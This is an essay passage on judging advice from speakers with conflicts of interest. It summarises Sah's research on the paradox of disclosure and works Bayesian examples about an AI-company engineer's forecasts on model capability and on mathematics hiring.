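Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man offered ferry passengers either $5 for completing a survey or a lottery with a lower average payout. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did. Passengers who were told about the bonus trusted him less, but they didn't want to imply that he was biased or to cost him his bonus. In related experiments, this pressure dropped when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. Somebody reading a forecast at home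 doesn't feel this pressure, but a student hearing one from a recruiter in person might.

Disclosing a bias sometimes makes a speaker sound more expert. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video in which an actor playing a surgeon discussed two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. An engineer who begins "I work at an AI company, so I'm biased" may also sound more expert. Sah recommends that listeners get the disclosure before the advice, from someone other than the speaker, and have time to think about it.

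### Two forecasts from one engineer

Suppose an engineer at an AI company makes two forecasts in the same talk. She says that by the end of 2027, her company's model will fully solve at least 20% of a new set of open problems chosen by outside mathematicians. She also says that in 2036, American universities will advertise at most half as many permanent mathematics posts as they did in 2025.

OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of its 4,000 problems in October 2026, and progress has been fast, so a listener might start by giving the first forecast a 40% chance of being true. The engineer has seen the unreleased model at work, and she will look foolish in about a year if she is wrong. Suppose she would make this forecast with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. She is then about 2.4 times as likely to make it if it is true, which raises the listener's belief from 40%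 to 61%.

For the second forecast, the listener thinks there is a 12% chance that hiring will halve if the model passes that test and a 4% chance if it doesn't. Before the talk, her forecast is

0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 7%.

After hearing the first forecast, she replaces 40% with 61%, and the answer rises to 9%. The engineer's inside knowledge justifies only that increase, because the engineer knows more than other people about the model but not about the rest of the question.

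The engineer's "yes" on jobs adds almost nothing further. She has never sat on a hiring committee, her colleagues all expect enormous change, and nobody will check her forecast for ten years. If she would say "yes" with probability 0.95 when the forecast is true and 0.9 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and the listener's estimate stays at about 9%. If the listener raised that estimate again because the engineer is so impressive on AI, the listener would be counting the same knowledge twice.

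The listener's different starting points don't explain the contrast. If she had started at 20% for both claims, hearing the engineer would have raised her estimate to 37% for the first and 21% for the second.

To learn more about jobs, the listener should ask people who know how departments hire, though they have stakes too. A dean who assures applicants that hiring will hold up has a stake in saying so, and her claim deserves the same small adjustment as the engineer's. A dean who admits that she plans to replace only one in three retiring professors is speaking against her interest. If that admission were four times as likely when hiring is about to halve as when it isn't, it would raise the listener's estimate of the chance of halving from 9% to 28%. Four is probably too high, since one dean knows the plans of only one university.
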